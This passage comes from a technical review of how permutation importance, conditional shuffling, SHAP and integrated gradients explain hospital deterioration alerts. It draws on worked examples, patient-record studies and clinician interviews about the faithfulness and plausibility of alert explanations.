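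When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them in order of their weights for all three kinds of model. The researchers then gave the first two inputs, which both had a weight of 1, a correlation of 0.9. In forests and neural networks, these two inputs ranked above the three others with the same weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2. In the linear models, the order stayed correct.

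In another test, they reduced the weights of the correlated pair to 0.8, so both should have ranked below the inputs with a weight of 1. With few cases, even a weak correlation pushed the pair above those inputs. More data solved the problem for weak correlations but only reduced it for strong ones.

To find out why, Hooker and Mentch used an even simpler outcome that depended on one input, and added a second input that had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. On a ward, the first could be systolic pressure and the second mean pressure. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training patients in the same final group, or leaf. No training patient has a very low systolic pressure and a high mean pressure, so the leaf that covers this combination contains patients with other readings. In some trees both of their pressures are low, and in others both are high. Shuffling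 the mean pressure therefore changes the forest's prediction a good deal, even though mean pressure has no effect on the outcome.

Neural networks' errors are less systematic. Far from the training data, predictions varied widely from one trained network to the next, and this variation also adds to the importance scores.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input test. Random forests again inflated the importance of the correlated pair, but this time the neural networks hardly did. The networks explained about 99% of the variation in new data, so they had presumably learned the weighted sum well enough to apply it outside the range of the training cases.

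The same researchers also used records of house prices in Boston, where a linear regression failed badly. It included products of pairs of inputs, which can become enormous when two values don't belong together. Ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, the highest of any input, but this fell to 0.72 when the researchers restricted the shuffling to plausible values. The random forest was barely affected this time, so the type of model alone isn't enough to predict how much extrapolation will matter. Neither study used hospital data, so they don't show how large the problem is for deterioration scores.

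*TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated an input's importance. In its simulations, correlated inputs scored much higher with ordinary shuffling than with shuffling restricted to plausible values, while independent inputs scored about the same with both. That gap alone does not prove extrapolation errors, because Model A, as shown later, also has a large gap but makes no such errors.

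### A useless input that scores above zero

Even in a linear model, permutation importance can assign importance to an input whose true weight is zero if that input is correlated with useful ones, as *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) proves.

Training on a limited number of patients never recovers the true weights exactly. Suppose risk depends on systolic pressure with a weight of 1 and not at all on mean pressure, but training produces weights of 0.8 and 0.2 (leaving out the minus signs). Because the two pressures are so similar, the trained model's mean squared error is only 0.008 higher than the true model's. If an analyst shuffles the mean pressures, the part of the error that comes from the wrong weights rises from 0.008 to 0.080. Mean pressure therefore gets an importance of 0.072, even though risk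 does not depend on it.

In general, as the number of test patients grows, the importance approaches

$$2\,\hat{w}_j\,u^{\top}\Sigma\,(w-\hat{w})$$

Here $\hat{w}_j$ is the useless input's weight after training, and $u$ describes how the other inputs predict that input. $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the other inputs, and $w-\hat{w}$ is the error in their weights. For the two pressures, the importance is 2 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.072. If the useless input were uncorrelated with the others, $u$ would be zero and so would the importance.

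Testing the model on more patients doesn't help, because none of these quantities depends on the number of test patients, but training it on more patients helps by bringing its weights closer to the true ones. Chamma and colleagues conclude that ordinary shuffling will produce false positives, identifying inputs as relevant when they aren't.

The importance of 0.072 for mean pressure is reasonable as a description of this model, which does use mean pressure and would be less accurate if its values were shuffled. It is wrong as a statement about what helps to predict deterioration.

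### Why importance can be too low or too high

The same choice explains how permutation importance can be either too high or too low. In model B, each blood pressure measurement scores 0.50, compared with 0.98 for breathing. The 0.50 understates how much the model depends on blood pressure, because when the analyst shuffles one pressure measurement, the other stays in place and preserves half of the effect.

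But 0.50 is too high as a measure of what one pressure adds to the other. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that the permutation importance of a correlated input need not shrink as the correlation approaches 1. In model B, it would still be 0.50 at a correlation of 0.999, even though a hospital could then drop either pressure and lose almost nothing. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for the ten-input test. When they counted only the information that an input doesn't share with others, the true importance of each correlated input fell from 0.1667 to 0.0332 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. Ordinary shuffling of the linear model gave values that stayed close to 0.1667.

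Extrapolation can add a further error in flexible models, because some of the change in the prediction comes from predictions for combinations of measurements that no patient could have. In a random forest that uses several pressures, splitting the credit among them lowers the importance of each, while extrapolation raises it. An analyst who has only the final importance score can't tell which effect was larger, so there is no standard correction.

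### Remedies, tested on the two models

The remedies keep correlated inputs together, restrict the shuffling to plausible values, or train a new model. The table shows the results of each for models A and B. The first three rows give the mean squared change in the score. The last two give the increase in squared error after retraining, assuming that each model describes the true relationship.

| Method | Pressures in model A | Pressures in model B | Breathing in both |
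|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one input | systolic 2.00, mean 0 | 0.50 each | 0.98 |
| Shuffle both pressures together | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.98 |
| Shuffle conditionally | systolic 0.38, mean 0 | 0.095 each | 0.98 |
| Retrain without one input | systolic 0.19, mean 0 | 0.0475 each | 0.49 |
| Retrain without both pressures | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The analyst shuffles systolic and mean pressure as a pair, so each patient gets both readings from the same other patient. This measures how much the model depends on blood pressure. In both models, blood pressure is now about twice as important as breathing. The small difference between 2.00 and 1.90 is real, because model B averages two readings that don't always match, so its score varies slightly less.

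For model B, the separate importances add up to 1.00, which is 0.90 less than the joint importance, because the two pressures tend to push the score in the same direction. Hooker and Mentch note that no single input's importance is enough to recover the joint one. They recommend removing or shuffling pairs of inputs together and then retraining, which is the most reliable check they know of.

Grouping also removes the impossible patients whose mean pressure is above their systolic pressure, but only if the group is complete. If the model also uses the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours and the analyst leaves it out of the group, shuffling can still give a patient a latest reading below that minimum. Someone therefore has to decide which inputs belong together. This is easy for haemoglobin and haematocrit, since a nurse learns much the same thing from either. It is harder for saturation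 and extra oxygen, because a combined "oxygen" entry would hide whether the patient's saturation fell or staff had to give more oxygen.

In **conditional permutation**, the analyst shuffles an input only among values that are plausible given the patient's other inputs. Chamma and colleagues train a random forest to predict the input from all the others, subtract each prediction from the real value, shuffle the differences among the patients, and add the shuffled differences to the predictions.

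For the patient with both pressures at −2, the expected mean pressure given the systolic pressure is 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, which leaves a leftover of −0.2. Replacing it with another patient's leftover of +0.3 gives a new mean pressure of −1.8 + 0.3 = −1.5, which is believable for a patient with a systolic pressure of −2.

This procedure fixes the problem of the useless input. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the importance of mean pressure falls from 0.072 to exactly 0. In simulations with 100 inputs in ten correlated blocks, Chamma and colleagues found that as the correlation increased, ordinary shuffling exceeded the intended false positive rate of 5%, while conditional shuffling stayed at that rate. However, the two methods ranked relevant inputs above irrelevant ones about equally well, so the advantage of conditional shuffling was in deciding which inputs to rule out.

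They also compared the methods on 8,357 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large health study. In a model that predicted age, conditional shuffling rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary shuffling had accepted. There is no way to check which method was right about those 16. Most inputs in that data were also only weakly correlated.

Borgonovo and colleagues show that conditional permutation can still push a reading outside the range of the real data when it adds the shuffled residuals. To prevent this, they convert each input to its position on a bell curve, shuffle the residuals there and convert the result back, which keeps every new value within the observed range.

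When the goal is to list the reasons for an alert, the larger problem is that conditional shuffling gives too little credit to any input that is strongly correlated with another. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows that in a linear model, the variation in the score that an input causes once the others are known is $\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$. Doubling this gives the 0.38 and 0.095 in the table. As the correlation $\rho$ approaches 1, this variation goes to zero however large the weight $\beta$ is. Chamma and colleagues also acknowledge that if two inputs are nearly identical, both get an importance of 0.

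In the example, conditional shuffling ranks breathing first in both models, even though ordinary shuffling ranked systolic pressure first in model A. The result is worse for a single alert. The patient's systolic pressure of −2 is only 0.2 lower than expected from the mean pressure, so it contributes 0.2 to model A's score. In model B, each pressure contributes 0.1. Breathing contributes 1.05. A nurse who saw this list on a screen would conclude that blood pressure hardly mattered, although the patient's low blood pressure accounts for about two-thirds of the score.

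Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional methods, but Zhu and Apley consider underestimation just as worrying as extrapolation, partly because a correlation in the training data may not last. On a ward, for example, how saturation relates to extra oxygen depends partly on when staff start giving oxygen. If a hospital changed its oxygen rules, it would need to know how strongly the model responds to each input separately, and conditional importance would understate both.

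Zhu and Apley propose a third approach that makes only small changes to an input, close to the values of real patients, and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction. This avoids both extrapolation and the loss of importance through correlation. For models A and B, it would give the squared weights, which are 1.00 and 0 for the pressures in A, 0.25 for each pressure in B, and 0.49 for breathing. Breathing would still come first in model B, so the method doesn't solve split credit. It also describes whole models rather than single predictions.

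Retraining without the input shows how much performance would drop if the ward stopped recording a measurement. If model A describes the true relationship, removing systolic pressure lowers performance by only 0.19, because the retrained model can use mean pressure instead. Removing both pressures lowers it by 1.00.

For single inputs, these numbers are half of those from conditional shuffling, as Hooker and Mentch prove for linear models. Conditional shuffling gives larger numbers because it replaces the input with a random plausible value, which is on average further from the truth than the best guess that a retrained model in effect uses. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, conditional shuffling and three versions of retraining agreed on the order of the inputs, and all four lowered the importance of the correlated pair.

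They also tried one of these versions on hourly records of bicycle rentals, shuffling an input and then retraining the model. Temperature ranked high by a random forest's ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining, presumably because other inputs, such as the season, contain much of the same information.

Retraining without an input differs from training a model on that input alone, which *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls marginal importance. If model A is the true relationship, mean pressure alone would reduce the squared error by 0.81 and breathing alone by 0.49, although mean pressure adds nothing once systolic pressure is known.

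Conditional shuffling needs an extra model to predict each input from the others, and retraining needs a new version of the deterioration model for each input tested. For eCARTv5, which has 97 inputs, either method could require up to 97 additional models. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the journal version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, includes this requirement in its subtitle, "variable importance requires at least one more model". Shuffling a group of inputs needs no extra model, but someone has to decide which inputs belong in the group.

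### Does SHAP avoid the problem?

SHAP involves the same choice because it has to fill in values for inputs it treats as unknown. Marginal SHAP takes these values from other patients, whether or not those values fit the known inputs. Conditional SHAP uses only values that are plausible given the known inputs. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026), recent versions of widely used SHAP software use the marginal kind by default.

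Marginal SHAP doesn't help with models A and B. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) shows that, in a linear model, it gives each input its weight times its value. The contributions are therefore the same as in the first table, with systolic pressure first in A and breathing first in B.

SHAP also extrapolates. In the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house for which the regression predicted a value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), while SHAP gave the property tax rate a contribution of 448. One of the artificial houses in the calculation had a predicted value of −1000. Large contributions of opposite sign can cancel out, so the total may look normal even if the individual contributions are meaningless.

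Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients but changes what the contributions mean. In model A, the two pressures of the patient with both at −2 together contribute 2.0. Learning systolic pressure first raises the expected contribution from 0 to 2.0, and mean pressure then adds nothing. Learning mean pressure first raises it to 1.8, because a low mean pressure suggests a low systolic one, and systolic pressure then adds the remaining 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives 1.1 for systolic pressure and 0.9 for mean pressure.

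| Conditional SHAP | Systolic | Mean | Breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

The lists are now much closer, but the top reason still changes from systolic pressure to breathing. Model A's list also includes 0.9 for mean pressure, an input the model never uses. Zhu and Apley regard this as a severe drawback. In their analysis of a linear model with two inputs, the average importance of an unused input approaches that of the used one as the correlation approaches 1. A technician who tried to find out why a faulty mean pressure reading had affected model A would be looking for an effect that doesn't exist.

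Conditional SHAP does not make a ranking stable either. Caraker and colleagues prove that retraining can reverse the order of two correlated inputs under conditional SHAP if the inputs have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiments support this result but are weaker evidence than the proof, because the software they used only approximates conditional SHAP.

Gnasso doesn't think that either marginal or conditional SHAP is right in general. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that they measure different things. Marginal SHAP measures how the prediction would change if somebody set an input to a different value, which is useful for finding errors in the model. Conditional SHAP measures how the expected prediction changes once an input is known, which is useful for studying what the data reveal about patients. The two give the same results only if the inputs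 are independent.

The method that is easiest to understand may be less realistic. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version of SHAP that treats all unknown inputs as independent of each other, although this makes impossible combinations even more common.

In an alert, a hospital can avoid much of this dispute by showing blood pressure as a single reason. In both models, the pressures contribute a total of 2.0 to the patient's score, and breathing contributes 1.05, with marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and single-patient permutation of the pair. The nurse would therefore see low blood pressure first and fast breathing second, whichever model the hospital had bought. Adding up the separate contributions works here because the models are sums and breathing is independent of blood pressure. In a model made of decision trees, the software would have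 to replace the pressures together.

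## Tests of alert explanations on patient records

Researchers can use invented patients to show how a list of reasons goes wrong, but they need real records to measure how often this happens. They can generate thousands of explanations from stored records without affecting anyone's care. Deciding which explanations are right is hard because the records contain each patient's measurements and outcome but not the true reason for an alert. Some researchers have asked clinicians whether the reasons look sensible or compared the reasons with what later went wrong with the patient. Others have deleted the listed inputs to see whether the prediction changes.

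### Forty alerts and three raters

Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, compared eight ways of choosing the reasons given for an alert, including random choice. They used more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. About 8% of the patients died in hospital. In their set-up, a doctor finishes a ward round 12 hours after the patient's admission. A model then recalculates the patient's risk of dying in hospital every two hours until a new team takes over at 24 hours. It sends an alert if the risk is at least 0.2 and at least 1.5 times what it was at the round. The explanation lists three results that arrived after the round, each from a different test.

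The researchers picked 40 alerts at random from patients with at least 40 new events since the round, because a doctor could simply read through a shorter record. An intensive care doctor and two medical students rated more than 800 new laboratory results and vital signs from 1 to 5 for how likely each was to mean that the patient had got worse. They could see the patient's chart up to the round. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as correct.

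Four of the methods use a neural network. Gradients measure how much the predicted risk would change if a result were slightly higher or lower. Attention uses the weights that a network learns to place on earlier events. Smoothed changes credit each result with the change in predicted risk when it arrived, using a network whose training discourages sudden jumps in risk. Temporal integrated gradients, the researchers' main proposal, compares new results with the patient's earlier ones.

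The statistical methods need only counts from past patients, not a prediction model. An odds ratio, for example, compares the odds of death for temperatures in a given range with the odds for all other temperatures. The Rothman index divides the risk of death in that range by the risk at an average temperature. In the versions marked "change" in the table, the researchers subtracted the highest weight that the same test had before the round, so a heart rate that had been fast all day received no weight.

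| Method | Top three results rated correct (95% interval) | Kidney test, top result correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Smoothed changes in risk | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) | 0.47 |
| Odds ratio, change | 0.52 (0.39–0.63) | 0.40 |
| Rothman index, change | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.44 |
| Odds ratio, new results | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
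| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |

The raters accepted an average of 1.7 of the three results on each list (0.57) with temporal integrated gradients. They accepted 0.7 of the three even when the results were chosen at random, presumably because very sick patients have many worrying results. The best method and the statistical ones clearly did better than chance, but 40 alerts are too few to distinguish a score of 0.57 from one of 0.52.

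### Comparing patients with their own earlier values

Temporal integrated gradients can show a doctor how changes since the last round have affected a patient's predicted risk. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a temperature that rises from 36.7°C to 38.9°C. Suppose the predicted risk climbs from 0.2 to 0.5 between 37.8°C and 38.2°C and is flat on either side. Ordinary gradients attribute none of the increase to the fever, because a slightly different temperature at 38.9°C would not change the risk. Temporal integrated gradients moves the temperature in small steps from the old value to the new one, adds up the changes in risk and attributes the full 0.3 increase to the fever.

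With several inputs, all of them move from their old values to their new ones together. The contribution of input $j$ is

$$c_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ contains the patient's current results, $b$ contains the earlier ones and $f$ is the predicted risk. The integral is the average slope for that input along the way. The contributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so inputs that only matter together share the credit, as they do with SHAP.

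The comparison keeps the timing of every measurement. In another of the researchers' examples, a patient's temperature is 37.2°C at noon, 37.8°C at 13:00, 37.9°C at 14:00 and 38.3°C at 15:00. To explain a rise in risk since 13:30, the method replaces the last two readings with 37.8°C but keeps all four measurement times. Staff order more tests when they are worried about a patient, so a model can learn to treat the testing itself as a sign of danger. Because the number and timing of the tests stay the same, the method can attribute the rise in risk only to the measured values.

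One case shows how the choice of comparison affects the list. The risk for a patient with presumed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The odds ratio selected a temperature of 39.3°C, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The rater accepted the first two, although the patient had a fever and low urine output before the rise. Temporal integrated gradients selected low urine output, a diastolic pressure of 55 and a mean pressure of 74. Neither pressure was alarming by itself, but they had been 72 and 95 for hours beforehand. The raters accepted all three, although both pressures reflected the same drop in blood pressure.

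The method needs a model whose risk changes smoothly, such as a neural network. Decision trees, as in eCARTv5, produce a risk that changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to explain an alert. A hospital with a tree-based model could instead use SHAP with the patient's earlier values as the comparison.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delta-XAI* that most methods still analyse each time step independently. *Delta-XAI* adapts 14 existing methods to explain a change in the prediction, and *DeltaSHAP* adapts SHAP to do this for real-time patient monitoring.

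### A test with a known answer

For the kidney test in the table's last column, Hardt and colleagues could judge explanations without raters. They trained models to recognise acute kidney injury, which they defined as a rise in creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood) or low urine output. They counted an explanation as correct if its top result was any recent creatinine or urine value. On 100 patients with the condition, temporal integrated gradients was correct 55% of the time and random choice 10%.

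Only two measurements define the condition, but even the best method named something else for 45 of the 100 patients. The method may have missed what the model used, or the model may have learned to use a substitute, such as urea, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If the model did use urea, a list with urea at the top would describe the model correctly but still count as wrong, because the test compares lists with the definition of the condition and not with what the model used.

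A more basic limit of the main experiment is that one model sent the alerts, but the researchers explained the risk using other models or simple statistics. They did this to separate the quality of the alerts from the quality of the explanations, and they acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts. The 0.57 therefore measures how often a list contained signs of worsening that clinicians recognised, not how often the method explained an alert correctly.

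### Signals that come from treatment

Some inputs predict death because they reflect how staff treat very sick patients. In the MIMIC-III data, a tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) of 500 ml was associated with a high risk of death, even though 500 ml is normal. The main reason is that staff only recorded tidal volume for patients on a ventilator. But Hardt and colleagues found that 500 ml was a bad sign even among those patients. Doctors can set a ventilator to deliver a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, or a fixed pressure, which lets the volume vary. They choose fixed volume more often for serious cases and may switch to fixed pressure as the patient improves.

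The oxygen saturation of 100% in the sepsis case probably has a similar explanation. A healthy person can have a saturation close to 100%, but in intensive care a reading that high is more common in patients on a ventilator. The reading indicates risk indirectly, and lowering it would not help the patient.

A model can use such signals and still predict well, and a faithful explanation should list them. But readers may mistake the list for advice. A junior doctor who saw "tidal volume: 500 ml" as the top reason for an alert might change a setting that was fine. Hardt and colleagues left drugs out of their lists for this reason. For example, doctors give norepinephrine to raise the blood pressure of patients in shock, so patients who receive it have a high risk of death even though the drug lowers that risk.

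Comparing patients with their own earlier values helps with some of these signals. A tidal volume that stayed at 500 ml before and after the round gets zero credit, because $x_j - b_j$ is zero. But tidal volume would still get credit if a doctor had just switched the ventilator to a fixed volume. The problem is also common outside this data set. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, warns that ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure may reflect how sick a patient is or what treatment they get. Of the studies it covers, 64 explained their models, but few showed how the explanations would change what clinicians do.

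### Reading a diagnosis from the list

Some researchers also use the list to work out what is wrong with the patient. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built for ordinary wards at the Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane, Australia. The model predicts whether, in the next two to eight hours, a patient will trigger a "red flag", which is a vital sign outside the limits set by the hospital's existing warning system. The final model averages 1,000 decision trees.

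The inputs include breathing rate, heart rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, and systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. For each vital sign, the model gets the latest value and the lowest, highest and average values of the past 24 hours, among other summaries. SHAP can therefore spread the credit for one drop in blood pressure over a dozen or more correlated inputs. The software shows the ten inputs with the largest SHAP values for each patient.

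The paper presents two patients for whom the model predicted a red flag within four hours. For the first, the main contributor was a low breathing rate, along with oxygen saturation, extra oxygen and low systolic pressure. The researchers concluded that the risk was respiratory failure, "such as would occur with opiate excess". For the second, the main contributors were low systolic pressure, low temperature, low heart rate and oxygenation, and the researchers took these as a sign of sepsis or infection.

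The model supports the first conclusion only as far as "this patient may soon breathe too slowly". Its inputs are vital signs, age, sex and length of stay. Without drug charts, laboratory results or diagnoses, it has no direct way to distinguish a patient on too much morphine from one with a brain injury. Checking for opiates is sensible, but the idea comes from the doctor's knowledge, and the doctor could have thought of it after seeing the low breathing rate on the chart.

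The second conclusion is weaker. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) allows a rough check, as it lists typical values for patients with and without sepsis in Danish hospitals. The median pulse was 90 with sepsis and 77 without, and the median temperature 37.4°C with sepsis and 37.0°C without. Sepsis can also lower temperature, so the diagnosis is possible, but a slow pulse is, if anything, evidence against it. A drug that slows the heart would also explain a slow pulse with low blood pressure. The researchers give no diagnosis for either patient that would confirm or rule out sepsis.

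### A system that predicts the illness itself

Lauritsen and colleagues built a system, xAI-EWS, that estimates separate risks for sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury. They trained it on 163,050 hospital admissions, using 27 laboratory tests and six vital signs chosen by emergency doctors. For one patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis, the most important inputs were a high breathing rate, a high pulse and low albumin, a protein in the blood. Because the prediction already names the illness, the list of inputs only has to explain the prediction.

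The system uses deep Taylor decomposition, which starts with the neural network's output and passes it back through the layers to the inputs. Each connection gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. The researchers used a version that follows only positive contributions because it gives simpler lists, but these lists can't show that a normal measurement counted against the alert.

The records lacked the oxygen measurements needed to define acute lung injury, so the researchers instead counted patients who got breathing support through a mask. The model therefore partly predicts doctors' treatment decisions. Emergency specialists inspected the explanations by hand. It isn't surprising that the explanations looked reasonable, because the researchers had discussed the results with clinicians during development to make sure that the models learned some accepted medical relationships.

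### Checking the reasons against the next red flag

The Brisbane records allow a stricter check because they show which vital sign later triggered the red flag. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared that vital sign with the top reason on each list. The top reason counted as a match if it was the vital sign itself or any summary of it, such as its lowest value. The comparison included only patients for whom the model had correctly predicted a red flag within eight hours.

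| Model and method | Top reason matched the red flag | Lists headed by an administrative input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

The main administrative input was length of stay. With the decision trees, more than a third of the correct alerts would have given the nurse a reason like "has been in hospital for nine days". Leaving out those lists raised the match to between 75% and 80% for all three combinations. This result is hard to judge without knowing how often a list would match if it always named the most common trigger.

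A match doesn't confirm a diagnosis either, because different illnesses can lead to the same red flag. A list can also be faithful to the model and still count as wrong. For example, a model might correctly use a rising pulse to predict a drop in blood pressure, and a faithful list would then name the pulse instead of the blood pressure.

The group became more cautious over time. In 2022 they wrote that the explanations could guide the choice of treatment, and in 2023 that they were "potentially reliable and actionable". *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024) reported almost the same range of matches, 0.47 to 0.8, but concluded that the explanations were "not trustworthy to guide clinical interventions". The group still considered them useful for finding faults in a model.

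### How much the lists disagree

The 2023 study by Brankovic and colleagues also compared the methods' lists for the same patient. The methods agreed on the top reason in 84% of cases. Agreement was 82% when naming the same vital sign was enough, which is odd, because that should be easier than naming the same input. The methods agreed on the top two reasons, in either order, in 20% of cases and on the top three in less than 3%, so a nurse who sees three reasons beside an alert would almost never see the same three with every method.

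Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the models being explained. In Brankovic, Huang and colleagues' *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition shared only two of their five most important inputs across all patients, but they were apparently explaining different kinds of model. When the 2023 study applied both methods to the same neural network, their top five inputs in the first run were the same but in a different order. Correlated inputs add to the disagreement, since one list may include a patient's latest oxygen saturation and another the lowest.

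The choice of explanation method affects which inputs rank highest, even for the same model. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compares SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's predictions for cases similar to the patient. The two methods had one to four of their top five inputs in common, depending on the model and disease stage. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which compares six methods, the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

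The same input can even raise the predicted risk in one model and lower it in another. In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) trained four models on the same intensive care records and used SHAP to explain their predictions for the same two patients. One patient had a temperature of 40.6°C. In two of the models, a random forest and a logistic regression, this temperature was the second strongest factor lowering the predicted risk of death. The patient survived, but few doctors would consider a dangerously high fever a good sign.

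Explanations can also change within minutes. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 explanation methods to a model that makes a new prediction of circulatory failure every five minutes. For two patients already in circulatory failure, the explanations from several types of method, including permutation, changed markedly from one prediction to the next.

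Permutation had a particular problem because the software changed only one input at one moment, out of 465,696 values per patient (231 inputs at 2,016 moments). Changing one blood pressure reading has little effect if the readings five minutes before and after stay in place, and the resulting maps looked like random noise. Shuffling a measurement's whole recent history together would be a fairer test. The researchers favour methods that force explanations to change smoothly, but smoothing makes explanations look steadier whether or not the model is steady.

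Disagreement doesn't show which list is wrong. Brankovic and colleagues argue that if explanations differ, at least some must be incorrect. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many methods calculate different quantities, so they need not agree. It recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output and use the same comparison values. That is good advice for an analyst, but a nurse usually sees one list and can't tell that another method would have produced a different one.

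### Plausible lists and faithful lists

Clinicians' ratings measure plausibility, meaning whether a list makes medical sense. Plausibility is useful because a plausible list can direct a busy doctor to the results that matter most. Ratings can also reveal a problem with a model, for example when a list gives a temperature of 40.6°C as a reason to expect survival.

But ratings can't establish faithfulness, which is whether the list names what the model actually used. In the 2019 study, odds ratios scored 0.52 without using any model. Suppose a model sends an alert because of a tidal volume of 500 ml while the patient's blood pressure is also falling. A list that names the blood pressure would get a high rating even though it is false, and the true list, which names the tidal volume, would get a low one. A hospital that chose its explanation method by ratings alone could choose the one that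 best hides the model's mistakes.

Faithfulness has to be tested on the model. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted inputs and measured how far the predicted probability fell. If an explanation is faithful, the probability should fall a lot without the inputs identified as important in the explanation, and very little without the others. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of 0.70 falls to 0.30 without the important inputs and to 0.60 without the rest. The drops are 0.40 and 0.10, and the researchers' combined score is 0.40 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.36.

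Fan and colleagues compared six methods with a random choice of inputs, using three prediction tasks and three neural networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients, the general method behind Hardt and colleagues' version, both did better than random choice in all nine combinations. LIME did worse than random choice in three. Integrated gradients also did better than SHAP in seven. They advise against SHAP partly because explaining the predictions for 137,778 patients would take an estimated 300 hours. That is about eight seconds per patient, which would hardly matter for a single alert.

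Deletion has some of the same weaknesses as permutation. It can miss an input if another input alone is enough to raise the risk, and it can create impossible patient records.

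## What nurses and doctors say about explained alerts

Researchers have mostly interviewed small groups of clinicians, often with a prototype on the screen, to learn whether nurses want a list of reasons with an alert and what they would do with it. Tests on patient records can show whether the list is faithful to the model, but they can't answer these questions.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia. Half had more than 20 years of experience. Eleven had used computerised decision tools, none of which used AI, and the other three still charted observations on paper.

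### Two explanations for one alert

Each clinician looked at a mock-up of an alert system that used the Brisbane model for predicting red flags. The mock-up showed a list of patients at risk, the chosen patient's vital signs over the past 24 hours, and the three inputs that had contributed most to the prediction. The clinicians also received the patient's diagnoses and procedures.

The researchers chose two real patients whose deterioration the model had correctly predicted. For each patient, they showed two lists of reasons, produced by different explanation methods. For the first patient, one list put the vital sign that set off the red flag at the top, while the other left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

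The conflict between the lists didn't trouble the clinicians much. A senior doctor said that clinicians often reach the same conclusion from different evidence, and two others made a similar point. Six said that they trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. Twelve would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and then work out what was going on. (These numbers count the people who raised a point at least once, so the rest did not necessarily disagree.)

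The clinicians saw more use for explanations when the patient's condition or the decision was complex. A paediatric nurse said that a prediction about which bed a patient will need requires little explanation, unlike a diagnosis of pneumonia that could be confused with chronic lung disease. Two people thought junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a clinician is new to a tool, and matter less once the clinician has seen it perform well. Eleven of the 14 clinicians they interviewed said that trust comes from repeated use and good results. But the researchers interviewed each clinician only once, and none had worked with an AI-based tool, so the clinicians were predicting this decline, which the study did not observe.

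### Would they notice a misleading list?

The clinicians could see the conflict only because the researchers showed them both lists. A nurse on a ward usually gets one list, so she can only compare it with her own view of the patient. The clinicians in the study seemed to rely on this comparison anyway. Twelve said they trust a tool more when it matches their own thinking. A senior doctor preferred the second method's list because "it fits with my ground truth". If the doctor was talking about the first patient, the preferred list left out the vital sign that triggered the red flag.

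With this comparison, clinicians can spot a list that looks strange, but not one that is plausible and wrong about the model. If the software mixed up the lists of models A and B for the invented patient with low blood pressure and fast breathing, a clinician could not tell, because the patient has both signs.

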